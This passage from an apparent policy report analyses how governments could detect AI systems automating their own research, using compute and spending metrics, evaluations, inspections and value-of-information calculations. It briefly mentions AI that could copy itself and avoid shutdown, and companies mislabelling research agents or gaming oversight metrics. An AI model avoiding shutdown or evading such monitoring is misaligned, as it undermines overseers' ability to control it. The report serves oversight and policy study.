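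A bigger difficulty is deciding what counts as internal inference. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, point out that companies also use computing power to generate artificial training data, and that reinforcement learning consists largely of running the model. If a company counts either as internal inference, a new training method could make the figure jump even if AI had taken over no research tasks. A cap like the one in SB 27 would also give companies a reason to choose the labels that suit them.

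The ratio can also miss automation. An agent that chooses experiments might need few chips for its own reasoning but start experiments that need thousands, and those chips would all be counted under "experiments". A reporting rule could address this by requiring developers to state whether a person or an AI started each large job.

Companies already track most of this to control their costs. Chan and colleagues note that large training runs require months of planning and reserved hardware, so officials could ask about planned uses as well as past ones and get some warning before a shift happens. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) similarly proposes that developers tell governments about upcoming training runs, including the computing power involved, without sharing this information with rival developers.

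### The capital share of research spending

The second of Chan and colleagues' metrics on computing power is the capital share:

capital share = computing costs for research and development ÷ all research and development spending

As AI does more of the work that people used to do, companies' spending should shift from salaries to chips. Companies already record both for their budgets and taxes, so reporting the split would take little extra work. It would also reveal less about a company's strategy than a full breakdown of its computing power would.

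But the capital share rises for many other reasons, including larger training runs, higher chip prices and waste. The next table starts with an imaginary company that spends 60 units on computing power and 40 on everything else.

| What happens | Computing power | Everything else | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| AI replaces half of the other spending | 80 | 20 | 80% |
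| The company doubles its computing power for larger training runs | 120 | 40 | 75% |
| Chip prices rise by half | 90 | 40 | 69% |

An official who saw only the last column could hardly tell automation from a larger training budget. The problem is severe now because companies are buying chips so quickly. According to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, spending on computing power is growing 4x per year at Anthropic and 3x per year at OpenAI. Unless salaries grow as fast, the capital share will rise at both companies even if AI takes over no more of the research.

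If the capital share rose in 95% of dangerous cases and 90% of harmless ones, that signal would be worth nothing to the government in the earlier example. If internal inference outgrew customer use in 75% of dangerous cases and 30% of harmless ones, that signal would be worth 33 units. These rates are invented, but the gap between the two false alarm rates is realistic. The capital share is more useful alongside the full breakdown, which shows whether the extra money went to training or to AI agents.

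### The 2023 reporting threshold

The United States once required AI developers to make disclosures based on the computing power used in a single training run. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single arithmetic steps, such as a multiplication). For models trained mainly on genetic sequences, the threshold was 10²³. According to Kolt and colleagues, developers had to tell the federal government about their training activities, who owned and held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the results of "red-team" tests, in which people try to make a model misbehave. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

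A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 112 million chip-hours and cost about $225 million, according to Denain and Wu's method for estimating training costs. This assumes Nvidia H800 chips that run at a quarter of their top speed and cost $2 an hour each. With 50,000 chips, the run would last about three months.

The threshold determined which models a developer had to report on. It was a reasonable rough filter for large models, but it would be a poor way to detect self-acceleration, because AI that speeds up research may not make the final training run any larger.

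If better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that once needed 10²⁶ operations would need only about 4% as many after three years. Automated researchers would develop such algorithms, so rapid self-acceleration could bring dangerous models below the disclosure threshold.

Companies can also improve a model in the later stages of training, after it has learned from a huge body of text. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computing power than its predecessor GPT-4.5, even though the company's projected annual spending on research computing had risen from about $5 billion to about $9 billion. Someone watching only the size of the final run would have seen a decline. Epoch AI expected training runs to grow again once OpenAI learned how to scale up the later stages.

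A model can also do better if it uses more computing power to answer each question. A training threshold doesn't count that computing power because it is used after training. The threshold also doesn't distinguish between running ten copies of an automated researcher and running a million.

Most research computing does not go into final training runs. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024. Over slightly later periods, the figures were 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies. OpenAI spent the other $4.5 billion or so on experiments, artificial data, unreleased models and other research. On the assumptions above, that would pay for 20 runs at the threshold, but a company could spend it all on smaller experiments without ever crossing it. These figures are shares of spending. Experiments tend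 to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so they probably account for a smaller share of operations than of spending.

Training figures are more useful when officials combine them with test scores. If this year's model matches last year's with half the computing power, training has become twice as efficient. Chan and colleagues propose tracking this efficiency too, because successful automated research should produce large and sustained gains in it. The gains could also come from better data, or from methods that work best at large scale. But officials could at least check whether a jump in ability came from a much bigger training run, as Todd suggested was the case with Claude Mythos. Many leading companies stopped publishing the computing power behind their models in 2024, although the EU's AI Act requires some disclosure.

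### What the public figures show

The best public figures come from stock market filings and press reports. The table uses Epoch AI's breakdown of spending at three companies, its figure for OpenAI's inference costs, and Denain and Wu's figure for OpenAI's research computing. The last column treats every expense except the cost of serving customers as research spending, so the true capital shares are probably higher.

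| Company and period | Research computing | Serving customers | Research share of the two | Capital share, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% | Unknown |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% | 59% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% | 51% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% | 60% |

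Z.ai has by far the highest research share, but this is little evidence that AI has taken over its research, because the company had only $27 million in revenue and so needed few chips for customers. As with defects in AI's work, a trend within one company is more informative than a comparison between two.

Anthropic's disclosures now allow a rough comparison over time. The company spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of that went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers. So Anthropic spent more on research computing in those six months than in all of 2025, and the share spent on serving customers fell from about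 40%.

A sharp fall in the cost of serving customers, relative to what they paid, could explain much of this shift, which looks like the one Chan and colleagues would watch for. In 2025 Anthropic spent about 60 cents on computing power for customers for every dollar of revenue. In the first half of 2026 it spent less than 20 cents. Customers' share of the computing bill could therefore fall even as the business grew very quickly. The 2025 figures also come from press reports of the company's own projections, and the accounting may differ from the filing's.

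None of these figures separates the computing power used by Anthropic's research agents from that used by its training runs and experiments. That breakdown would be the most useful number for detecting self-acceleration, and it is still missing even for a company that has just disclosed its finances to investors.

### Can anyone check the figures?

Large data centers are hard to hide. Satellite images show the buildings, cooling equipment and power connections, often months before the chips start working. Analysts can then estimate a site's computing power from its estimated electricity supply. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, a one-gigawatt site can run about 700,000 chips.

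Converting electricity use into computing power depends on the type of chip, because newer chips do more computing with the same electricity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* takes OpenAI's annual power figures and assumes that the chips the company added each year resembled the mix Nvidia sold that year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. An estimate this precise is good enough to catch a company that reports half its true total, but not one that leaves out a tenth.

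Renting makes it harder to tell who is using a data center. OpenAI rents most of its computing power, and SpaceX rents some of its own to Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI. A government can learn whose models are running at a SpaceX site from SpaceX's records, but not from a satellite image. It can then compare those records with the report from the AI company renting the site.

Estimates for single training runs are much rougher. Denain and Wu estimate that training MiniMax's video model Hailuo 02 cost between $5 million and $51 million.

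How a company divides its computing power is even harder to check from outside, because a busy chip uses electricity whether it is serving customers or running research. Officials can check that the parts add up to a total that matches outside estimates, and that the amount for customers fits the company's revenue. Epoch AI used the second method for Anthropic in 2025. Revenue was $4.5 billion and the reported gross margin was 40%, so the estimated cost of serving customers was the other 60%, or $2.7 billion. But a company could describe its research agents as ordinary experiments and still pass both checks.

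A government may have no right to see records held abroad. IFP recommends that US intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor computing power in other countries without those countries' help, and that the Commerce Department track where US chips are sold. It also wants CAISI and the industry to develop technology for verifying how chips are used, with test sites, prizes and eventually a fully verifiable data center. These tools would matter most for an international limit on AI research, which each country would want to verify without handing over its companies' secrets.

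A government can send inspectors to companies in its own country. Chan and colleagues suggest software that would label each job on a company's chips, and inspectors could compare a random sample of the labels with the actual work. If 5% of the jobs had false labels, a sample of 100 would have a more than 99% chance of including at least one. If only 1% did, the chance would be about 63%. Inspectors should therefore check the largest jobs more often, since a few of those can use more computing power than thousands of small ones.

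## How can the value be estimated when experts disagree and measures overlap?

In the earlier example, the government knows its prior and adopts one measure at a time. Real officials have advisers whose estimates can differ by a factor of more than a hundred. The officials would also receive company reports, test results and figures on computing power at the same time, with partly overlapping information. Better data won't remove the problem soon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes "minimal empirical understanding" of what happens when AI automates its own development.

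### How far apart are the experts?

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs experiments on prediction, tried to narrow the gap in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It recruited 11 AI experts who were worried about the technology and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median worried expert 31.

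The worried group and the sceptics barely converged. The worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding wasn't the main cause of their disagreement.

The participants also looked for questions with answers due by 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7 for the median pair. Much-discussed topics such as AI's near-term economic effects were less useful. The worried experts most wanted evidence on whether researchers could align AI with human intentions, while the sceptics most wanted evidence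 on lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI seeking power.

A companion project, *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), searched for better questions. It drew 75 forecasting questions from interviews with 21 experts and 3 superforecasters. Eight skilled forecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The top question, about AI causing large-scale deaths and governments responding badly, had 6.34% of the value of perfect information, compared with 0.28% for the best of ten popular AI questions from forecasting websites.

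Those percentages measure how much uncertainty an answer removes. McCaslin and colleagues use entropy, which is highest when a probability is 50% and zero when it is 0 or 100%:

entropy(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

score = (entropy now − expected entropy after the answer) ÷ entropy now

A score of 100% means the answer would settle the matter. Dividing by the current entropy makes comparisons between people fair, because someone who is already nearly certain has little left to learn.

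The evaluation in the earlier example had a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 20%, and the prior was 10%. The entropy starts at 0.469 bits. An alarm would raise it to 0.890, because a probability of 31% is less certain than one of 10%, and a reassuring result would lower it to 0.179. Weighted by the probability of each result, the expected entropy is 0.364 bits, so the evaluation removes about 22% of the uncertainty on average.

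### Changed beliefs and changed decisions

Neither project measured what a policymaker most needs to know, which is how much better her decisions would be. An answer can change someone's beliefs a lot without changing what she should do. The reverse can also happen:

| Prior | Detection and false alarm rates | Uncertainty removed | Share of the value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% and 20% | 15% | 0 |
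| 10% | 80% and 20% | 22% | 58% |
| 11.1% | 55% and 50% | 0.1% | 5% |

By this measure, the government in the top row would learn more than twice as much as the eight forecasters expected to learn from their best question. But an alarm would raise its estimate of the probability of danger to only 3.9%, so it would still let the research continue. The government in the bottom row is exactly at the decision threshold, so even a very poor test is worth 4.4 units to it.

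Health economists make the same distinction. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) separates estimation problems, where better information means a more precise number, from decision problems, where it means fewer wrong choices. The forecasting projects addressed an estimation problem, so their low scores don't measure the value of evidence about AI for policy, and high scores wouldn't have either.

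A smaller survey came closer to what a government needs because it covered the results of evaluations. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters how likely AI progress was to become at least three times as fast before 2029. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When participants imagined that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the medians became 20.5% and 18%, so that one result would remove most of the disagreement between the two groups. High scores on RE-Bench, which has day-long tasks, would have given them little new information, since many already expected such scores by 2027.

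Suppose a government would restrict research once the chance of a tripling passed 11.1%. The experts would recommend restriction with or without the good result on month-long projects, but the superforecasters would change their recommendation because of it. The result is therefore valuable only to the superforecasters.

The groups still disagreed about the consequences. The experts' median probability was above 18% for each of four extreme events, such as a sudden doubling of the world's energy use, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap did not close when they assumed a tripling. The sample was tiny, and METR calls the results only suggestive, but they fit the earlier distinction between whether AI research speeds up and whether the speed-up is dangerous. Tests of research ability mostly provide evidence about whether research speeds up.

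### How the value depends on the prior

Using odds is the easiest way to see who should pay for a test. The decision threshold of 11.1% equals odds of 1 to 8. An alarm from the 80%/20% test multiplies the odds of danger by four, and a reassuring result divides them by four. The test can therefore change the decision of anyone who starts with odds of danger between 1 to 32 and 1 to 2, or roughly 3% and 33%.

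| Prior | After an alarm | After no alarm | Choice without the test | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.9% | 0.3% | Continue | 0 |
| 5% | 17% | 1.3% | Continue | 13 |
| 10% | 31% | 2.7% | Continue | 46 |
| 11.1% | 33% | 3% | Either | 53 |
| 20% | 50% | 5.9% | Restrict | 32 |
| 30% | 63% | 9.7% | Restrict | 8 |
| 50% | 80% | 20% | Restrict | 0 |

This test is worth nothing to a confident sceptic, who would ignore an alarm, or to a confident alarmist, who would ignore reassurance. Both might still value a more accurate test. One with a 95% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate would be worth about 3 units at a prior of 1% and 28 at a prior of 50%.

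Suppose, for illustration, that the two groups in the adversarial collaboration had given their 0.12% and 20% as probabilities of dangerous self-acceleration. The test would be worth nothing to the sceptics and 32 units to the worried experts. A government that thought each camp equally likely to be right would put the probability at about 10%. The test would be worth 46 units to that government, more than to either camp, because the government is undecided.

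That result depends on how the government averages the forecasts. McCaslin and colleagues use the geometric mean of the odds to find a compromise between two people's forecasts. Here that gives 1.7% instead of 10%, which makes the test worthless. A plain average makes more sense if one camp is basically right and nobody knows which, while the geometric mean makes more sense if both are making noisy guesses from the same evidence. The dispute over AI looks more like the first case, but officials should calculate the test's value both ways.

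People can also agree on the prior but disagree about how much a test reveals, a problem Toner and colleagues encountered at their workshop. An adviser who thinks the test's true rates are 60% and 50% would value it at 3 units, while her colleague values it at 46.

### What a second signal adds

Suppose the government with a prior of 10% buys two tests, each with rates of 80% and 20%. Assume also that they are independent, in the sense that once we know whether the danger is real, one result says nothing more about the other. Out of 1,000 cases, the results would be:

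| Result | Dangerous cases | Harmless cases | Probability of danger | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both raise an alarm | 64 | 36 | 64% | Restrict |
| Only one does | 32 | 288 | 10% | Continue |
| Neither does | 4 | 576 | 0.7% | Continue |

When the tests disagree, their results cancel out and the government is left with its prior estimate. It should therefore restrict only if both tests raise an alarm. Compared with acting on the first test alone, this avoids 144 needless restrictions, which gains 14.4 units per case on average, but misses 16 more real dangers, which loses 12.8. The two tests together are worth 47.6 units, only 1.6 more than one test.

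The second test is better value if the government orders it only after the first raises an alarm, because after a reassuring first result, nothing the second test found would change the decision. The total value is still 47.6, but the government needs the second test only 26% of the time. The second test is therefore worth up to about 6.2 units per use, compared with 1.6 if the government always buys both. If each test costs 5 units, the net value is 41 with one test, 37.6 with both, and 41.3 with the second ordered only after an alarm, provided that waiting for it does no harm.

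A more worried government should instead check reassuring results. With a prior of 20%, it would restrict after any alarm, so a second test is useful only when the first finds nothing. The second test adds 12.8 units overall and would be needed 68% of the time, so each use is worth about 19 units. McCaslin and colleagues describe the same choice in combining forecasting questions. Requiring two weak signals together gives a stronger signal, while accepting either one catches more of the cases that matter.

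Two tests can also be worth running together when neither is worth running alone. A government with a prior of 2% would ignore a single alarm because it would raise the probability only to 7.5%. Two independent alarms would raise it to about 25%, and the pair of tests is worth 6.3 units. Officials who valued each test separately would reject both.

Tests of different questions can overlap in value too. In the earlier example with five questions, learning whether oversight would fall behind was worth 40 units, and so was learning whether research ability would carry over to dangerous uses. Learning both would be worth 65 units, less than the sum of 80. An official who adds up the separate values of a long list of measures could easily get a total higher than the value of perfect information.

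### Reports from the same records

The most doubtful assumption in these calculations is that the sources are independent. A company's monthly report on computing power, its figures on research spending and an outside auditor's summary may all rely on the same internal logs. If staff mislabel research agents as ordinary experiments in those logs, all three documents will repeat the mistake, and a government that reads them will have only one independent piece of evidence.

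In a simple model, the second report repeats the first in some share of cases and is independent in the rest. If it repeats the first report in half of cases, it adds 0.8 units instead of the 1.6 it would add if it were always independent. If it repeats the first in 90% of cases, it adds 0.16. The overlap doesn't change how accurate each report is on its own, so checking their accuracy separately would not reveal it.

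Overlap also makes agreement between tests less convincing. With independent tests and a prior of 10%, two alarms raise the probability of danger to 64%. If the second test just repeats the first one's result half the time, two alarms raise it only to 40%. A government with the 10% prior should restrict in either case, but the overlap matters to one with a prior of 2%. Two alarms from the overlapping tests would raise its probability to 10.9%, just below the threshold, so the two tests are worth nothing to it. If its officials wrongly treated the tests as independent, they would calculate 25% and restrict.

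A second measure is more useful if it would go wrong for different reasons than the first. Estimates from satellite images and government tests of the model don't depend on a company's labels. Interviews with staff might reveal that the logs are misleading. A cruder measure from a separate source can therefore add more information than a precise one that uses the same records as the first.

Nobody has good estimates of these overlaps for AI. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged that it did not know how correlated its questions were, so it could not tell how people would update if several events happened together. *Conditional Trees* went a little further and asked forecasters about combinations of answers to four questions, such as yes to two and no to the others. Four questions have up to 16 such combinations, and ten would have up to 1,024.

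People can also disagree about how much two measures overlap. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* gives the example of one person who considers two questions redundant because he thinks both answers depend on the competence of institutions, and another who thinks the answers have separate causes. Officials should ask people with both views before deciding that two measures duplicate each other.

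### Getting usable numbers

Governments could calculate the value of reports and tests in much the way health services decide which medical research to fund. *Value of Information Analytical Methods*, by Rothery, Strong and colleagues, sets out good practice for this work. Officials would first list the actions they could take, such as continuing to monitor, capping computing power for research or halting the research, and when they would have to choose. They would also need a common unit for the losses. Britain's health service, for example, treats a year of life in full health as worth roughly £20,000 to £30,000 when it decides whether to fund a treatment.

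The next step is to ask experts who disagree for three probabilities about each measure. Each expert should give her prior probability that the danger is real, the chance of an alarm if it is, and the chance of an alarm if it isn't. It helps to also ask how likely she thinks an alarm is, and how likely the danger would be with and without one. If she expects an alarm 30% of the time and puts the danger at 40% after an alarm and 5% otherwise, her prior should be 15.5%. If she gave 10%, she should reconsider at least one of her answers. *The promise of conditional forecasting* treats such a mismatch as informative, because it can mean that considering the evidence has changed the person's mind.

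Recording the answers in advance also makes it possible to check later whether people changed their minds as much as they should have. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 people about a trial in which novices tried laboratory tasks with or without help from AI. The median forecast was that 27% of those with AI would complete the main tasks, but only 5.2% did. After learning this, 30 of the 65 people who answered again left their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak unchanged, and the median fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%. So small a change may have been right, since the trial covered only part of what causes outbreaks, but it shows that a surprising result can have little effect on the probability a government cares about.

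AI models can now supply forecasts cheaply. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a dashboard in September that combines the forecasts of four leading models. Their median probability that AI causes a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity was 0.47% by 2030 and 6% by 2050. The 2030 figure was 1.42 times as high if the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose to the upper end of the models' forecasts. By their estimates, a surprisingly high score would therefore be fairly weak evidence of a catastrophe.

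Estimating the value of a test requires conditional forecasts. Officials could ask AI models about all 1,024 combinations of ten questions, which would tire human forecasters. But Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that although AI matches top human forecasters on ordinary questions, it did significantly worse on conditional ones about a year ago. Researchers he spoke to think it still trails superforecasters on conditional questions.

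Forecasting the effect of a restriction is harder still, because a government is more likely to impose a cap when the danger is already obvious. Catastrophes might therefore be more common after caps even if every cap reduced the risk. To estimate how much harm a cap prevents, a forecaster has to compare the same situation with and without it. Abaluck (*Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, 2026) agrees that such comparisons matter more for decisions, but notes that the answers would depend heavily on the details of the rule.

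Forecasters have also underestimated AI progress. In late 2025 the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted that the best model would score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that a model reached 33% soon after the survey closed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters had underestimated progress over the previous 18 months more than AI experts had. This is a good reason to repeat the calculation with higher priors, although underestimating progress isn't the same as underestimating danger.

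### Simulating the results

With one test and two choices, the formula is enough. With several overlapping measures, it is easier to simulate many cases on a computer. For the 80%/20% test, the computer might generate 100,000 cases, about 10,000 of them dangerous, and give each a test result. It would then group the cases by whether the test raised an alarm and find the choice with the lower average loss in each group. The value of the test is the average loss from the best single choice for all cases, minus the average loss across all cases when each group gets its own best choice. The result is close to 46.

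The program has to make one choice for each group of cases. If it chose separately for each case, it would use the truth, which officials won't know, and would return 80, the value of perfect information.

Sorting into groups stops working when a measure can return thousands of figures, as a report on computing power can. *Calculating Partial Expected Value Of Perfect Information Via Monte-Carlo Sampling Algorithms* (2007) describes a solution with two loops. The outer loop draws one possible finding. The inner loop draws many cases consistent with that finding and calculates the average loss from each choice. The program then picks the choice with the lowest average loss and returns to the outer loop for another finding. A thousand findings with a thousand cases each would take a million runs, which is quick for a simple model and slow for a detailed one. Jackson and colleagues provide free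 software with faster methods.

The same simulation can show which uncertainty is most worth reducing. Suppose a restriction would prevent either 400 or 1,200 units of harm if the danger were real, with equal probability. The average is still 800, so the government would let the research continue. If it learned that the figure was 1,200, it would restrict the research and expect to gain 30 units. Because there is a one-in-two chance of that, finding out how well a restriction works is worth 15 units, even if the government learns nothing more about whether the danger is real.

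### Varying the assumptions and reporting a range

Officials should then change each assumption and see how much the answer moves. For the example with a value of 46, plausible ranges might give:

| Assumption | Range | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 1% to 40% | 0 | 53 |
| Detection rate | 60% to 90% | 30 | 54 |
| False alarm rate | 10% to 40% | 28 | 55 |
| Harm that restriction prevents | 400 to 1,600 | 14 | 54 |
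| Cost of a needless restriction | 50 to 200 | 20 | 48 |

The test is worth most somewhere in the middle of the ranges for the prior, the harm and the cost, where the government is least sure what to do. Estimating its value therefore requires trying values inside each range as well as at the ends. Trying only the ends is a common shortcut, but with priors of 1% and 40% it would suggest that the test is worthless.

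Some assumptions should change together. Jackson and colleagues jointly vary the numbers that describe how air pollution affects health, because those numbers are closely related. Similarly, someone who expects an intelligence explosion will probably have a high prior and also think that restriction would prevent a lot of harm. Running the calculation with each camp's complete set of numbers avoids combinations that nobody believes.

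A single final figure would hide the uncertainty in the estimate. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* argues that uncertainty about AI comes mainly from ignorance rather than randomness, and that ranges can express it better than single numbers. Its example is a die that definitely has a star on one side and might have one on each of three others. The chance of rolling a star could be anywhere from one in six to four in six, and a single number would hide how little is known about the die.

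Officials could tell ministers that the 80%/20% test is worth 46 units on their central assumptions, at least 14 if only one assumption other than the prior is wrong, and nothing if the prior is below 3% or above a third. If the test costs 5 units, ministers don't need to agree on whether the prior is 5% or 30%, because the test is worth buying at both. If it costs 20, it is worth buying only for priors between about 6% and 25%, so the prior would be worth debating.

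## What do the cheap measures cost, and can they do harm?

Reporting laws cost governments little. According to the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025), the state's Department of Justice expected to spend about $1.1 million in the law's first year and $2 million a year after that, mostly on eight staff. That estimate assumed companies would send incident reports to the department. Under the final law, companies send them to the Office of Emergency Services, so the true cost may differ.

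Reporting takes up companies' staff time. In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that developers report every quarter on their largest training runs and computing clusters. It estimated that this would take at most 15 companies a total of 5,000 hours a year (Federal Register, 2024), or about 333 hours each (Rinehart, 2025, *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*). At $100 an hour, roughly what California's economists assume for lawyers, this would cost the industry $500,000 a year. The government dropped the rule after President Trump revoked the order behind it.

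Trade groups called the estimate far too low, and official paperwork estimates are often inaccurate. Rinehart cites a 2018 review by Congress's auditors that found one estimate too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours. The highest figure he reports for the 2024 rule, from the head of a payments company, is $815,500 a year per company. Even at that rate, 15 companies would pay a total of about $12 million a year.

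Testing costs more. IFP puts the minimum for CAISI at $84 million a year, and the America First Policy Institute, another think tank, recommended $50 million to $100 million. California's Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) estimates that a proposed state commission to oversee frontier AI companies would cost tens of millions of dollars a year.

| Measure | Yearly cost | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcing SB 53 | About $2 million | California taxpayers |
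| Quarterly federal reports (proposed in 2024) | $0.5 million to $12 million | Up to 15 companies |
| California commission (proposed) | Tens of millions of dollars | Mostly AI companies, through fees and penalties |
| CAISI at the size IFP wants | At least $84 million | Federal taxpayers |

At those budgets, all four together would cost less than $200 million a year. Anthropic alone spent about that much every four days on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. The table leaves out the time companies' staff would spend helping auditors and embedded evaluators, and there is no official estimate of that time.

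If restricting harmless research would cost $100 billion, a unit in the earlier example is worth $1 billion, and the evaluation with rates of 80% and 20% is worth $46 billion. That evaluation would still cover a cost of $200 million if a needless restriction cost only about $435 million, as long as the harm from a missed danger shrank in proportion. But the evaluation with rates of 55% and 50% would be worth nothing however large the stakes were. For measures this cheap, the price matters much less than whether the results could improve a decision.

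### The case for buying early

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), by two researchers at the law and AI organization LawAI, makes the fullest argument for spending this money now. It starts from a real possibility that AI will transform society within ten years as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody knows what such AI could do or which rules it would need. Hiring experts, setting up secure testing and writing flexible legal powers takes years, so a government that waits until the danger is obvious will probably be unprepared.

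They also oppose detailed restrictions now, because governments predict technology badly. Congress regulated home taping in 1992, and the personal computer soon made the law mostly obsolete. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base of a leading model.

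Winter and Bullock want governments to spend almost without limit on information and expertise. They argue that the stakes would justify even a measure with a 95% chance of being useless. The only downside that should worry a government is slower innovation.

There is a strong case for buying cheap measures early, but a weaker one for almost unlimited spending. A small chance of "some positive impact" doesn't justify just any price, because the impact might be small too. AI experts are the scarcest input, and money can't quickly buy more of them. Winter and Bullock note that private pay for these experts can be many times a government salary, so a weak program may take staff from a better one. Britain gives its testing institute roughly ten times as much funding as CAISI gets, and Winter and Bullock think even that is far too little.

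IFP is more selective. It proposes five criteria for early measures, shown here with invented examples of measures that could fail them.

| Criterion | A measure that could fail it |
|---|---|
| Target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm | Reports on every company's use of AI |
| Slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible | Government approval for every minor update |
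| Cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the danger never appears | A large agency that studies only self-acceleration |
| Don't systematically disadvantage cautious companies and countries | Voluntary disclosure that careless rivals ignore |
| Don't create a regulator that someone is likely to misuse | Emergency powers with no time limit |

People with different priors can agree more easily on measures if those measures must have benefits even if the danger never appears. The 80%/20% evaluation doesn't help a government that thinks the probability of danger is 1% decide whether to restrict research. That government might still pay for the testing staff, because they can also check whether models help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

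One of IFP's recommendations is in tension with its concern for cautious companies. It wants companies to publish figures on research automation voluntarily and opposes requiring this by law. The most open company would then attract the most scrutiny. IFP replies that leading companies already know most of the general technical information, but they are less likely to know how fast a particular rival is automating its research.

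### Costs outside the budget

A cheap law can become more burdensome as legislators add requirements. California and New York passed their laws in late 2025, and by mid-2026 Illinois had added annual independent audits, according to KPMG (2026). The GW Regulatory Studies Center sees the three laws as an apparently coordinated set that moves American regulation towards the EU's model. A legislator who votes for a $2 million reporting system may therefore be helping to start a much larger regulatory system. But adding requirements can also be a sensible response to new evidence, and the incidents of summer 2026 gave lawmakers good reasons to do so.

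Winter and Bullock take seriously the worry that officials with new tools will look for reasons to use them. Suppose a new agency made the government five percentage points more likely to restrict harmless research without good evidence. If the research has a 90% chance of being harmless, the expected cost would be 4.5 units, or $4.5 billion on the scale above. That is more than 20 times the combined budgets, but far less than the value of a good evaluation.

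Winter and Bullock answer that reporting and testing are hard to abuse because they don't let officials stop anything. But the results help governments decide whether to restrict AI only if someone has the power to restrict it, and that power can be abused. Winter and Bullock rely on elected politicians to supervise the agencies, and they leave wider emergency powers out of their proposals. They point to a dispute in which the US government seemed to them to be using powers meant for wartime and foreign adversaries to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation.

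Reports can also leak. The 2024 rule would have kept companies' answers confidential, and *SB 53* exempts incident reports from California's public records law. But these protections don't stop spies, and an office holding reports from every leading company would be an attractive target. Winter and Bullock doubt that state governments can handle the most sensitive reports securely and would send those to federal agencies instead. A leaked research method could make the world less safe if it helped a developer with weaker precautions catch up.

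How much a leak could reveal depends on what officials ask for. Under the 2024 rule, the department would have responded to each company's regular email with questions about training, security and the results of safety tests, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. Winter and Bullock understate this when they describe the rule as about five companies each sending one email every few months.

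### How good information goes to waste

An alarming report is useless if it never reaches anyone who can act on it. Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services normally receives an incident report within 15 days, but the law doesn't let it restrict research in response. The public has to wait for an anonymized annual summary, starting in 2027, so an incident in early January 2027 might not appear until January 2028. If the length of task AI can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will grow eightfold in that year.

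IFP thinks CAISI's access to decision makers matters more than its size, and wants it to have a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet-level official. In the earlier example, the value of the 80%/20% evaluation would fall from 46 units to 11.5 if only a quarter of its alarms reached someone with the power to restrict research.

Once a metric has consequences, companies may also change what it measures (Goodhart's law). Managers can ask staff to overrule AI on trivial points if regulators worry when researchers rarely overrule it, and staff can leave code open on a second screen if regulators count hours of human review. If companies with something to hide learn to pass the 80%/20% evaluation more often, and its detection rate falls to 50%, its value drops from 46 to 22. Below a detection rate of 22.5%, the evaluation is worth nothing. Officials can make gaming harder by changing some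 tests without notice and comparing the results with records that companies keep for their own use.

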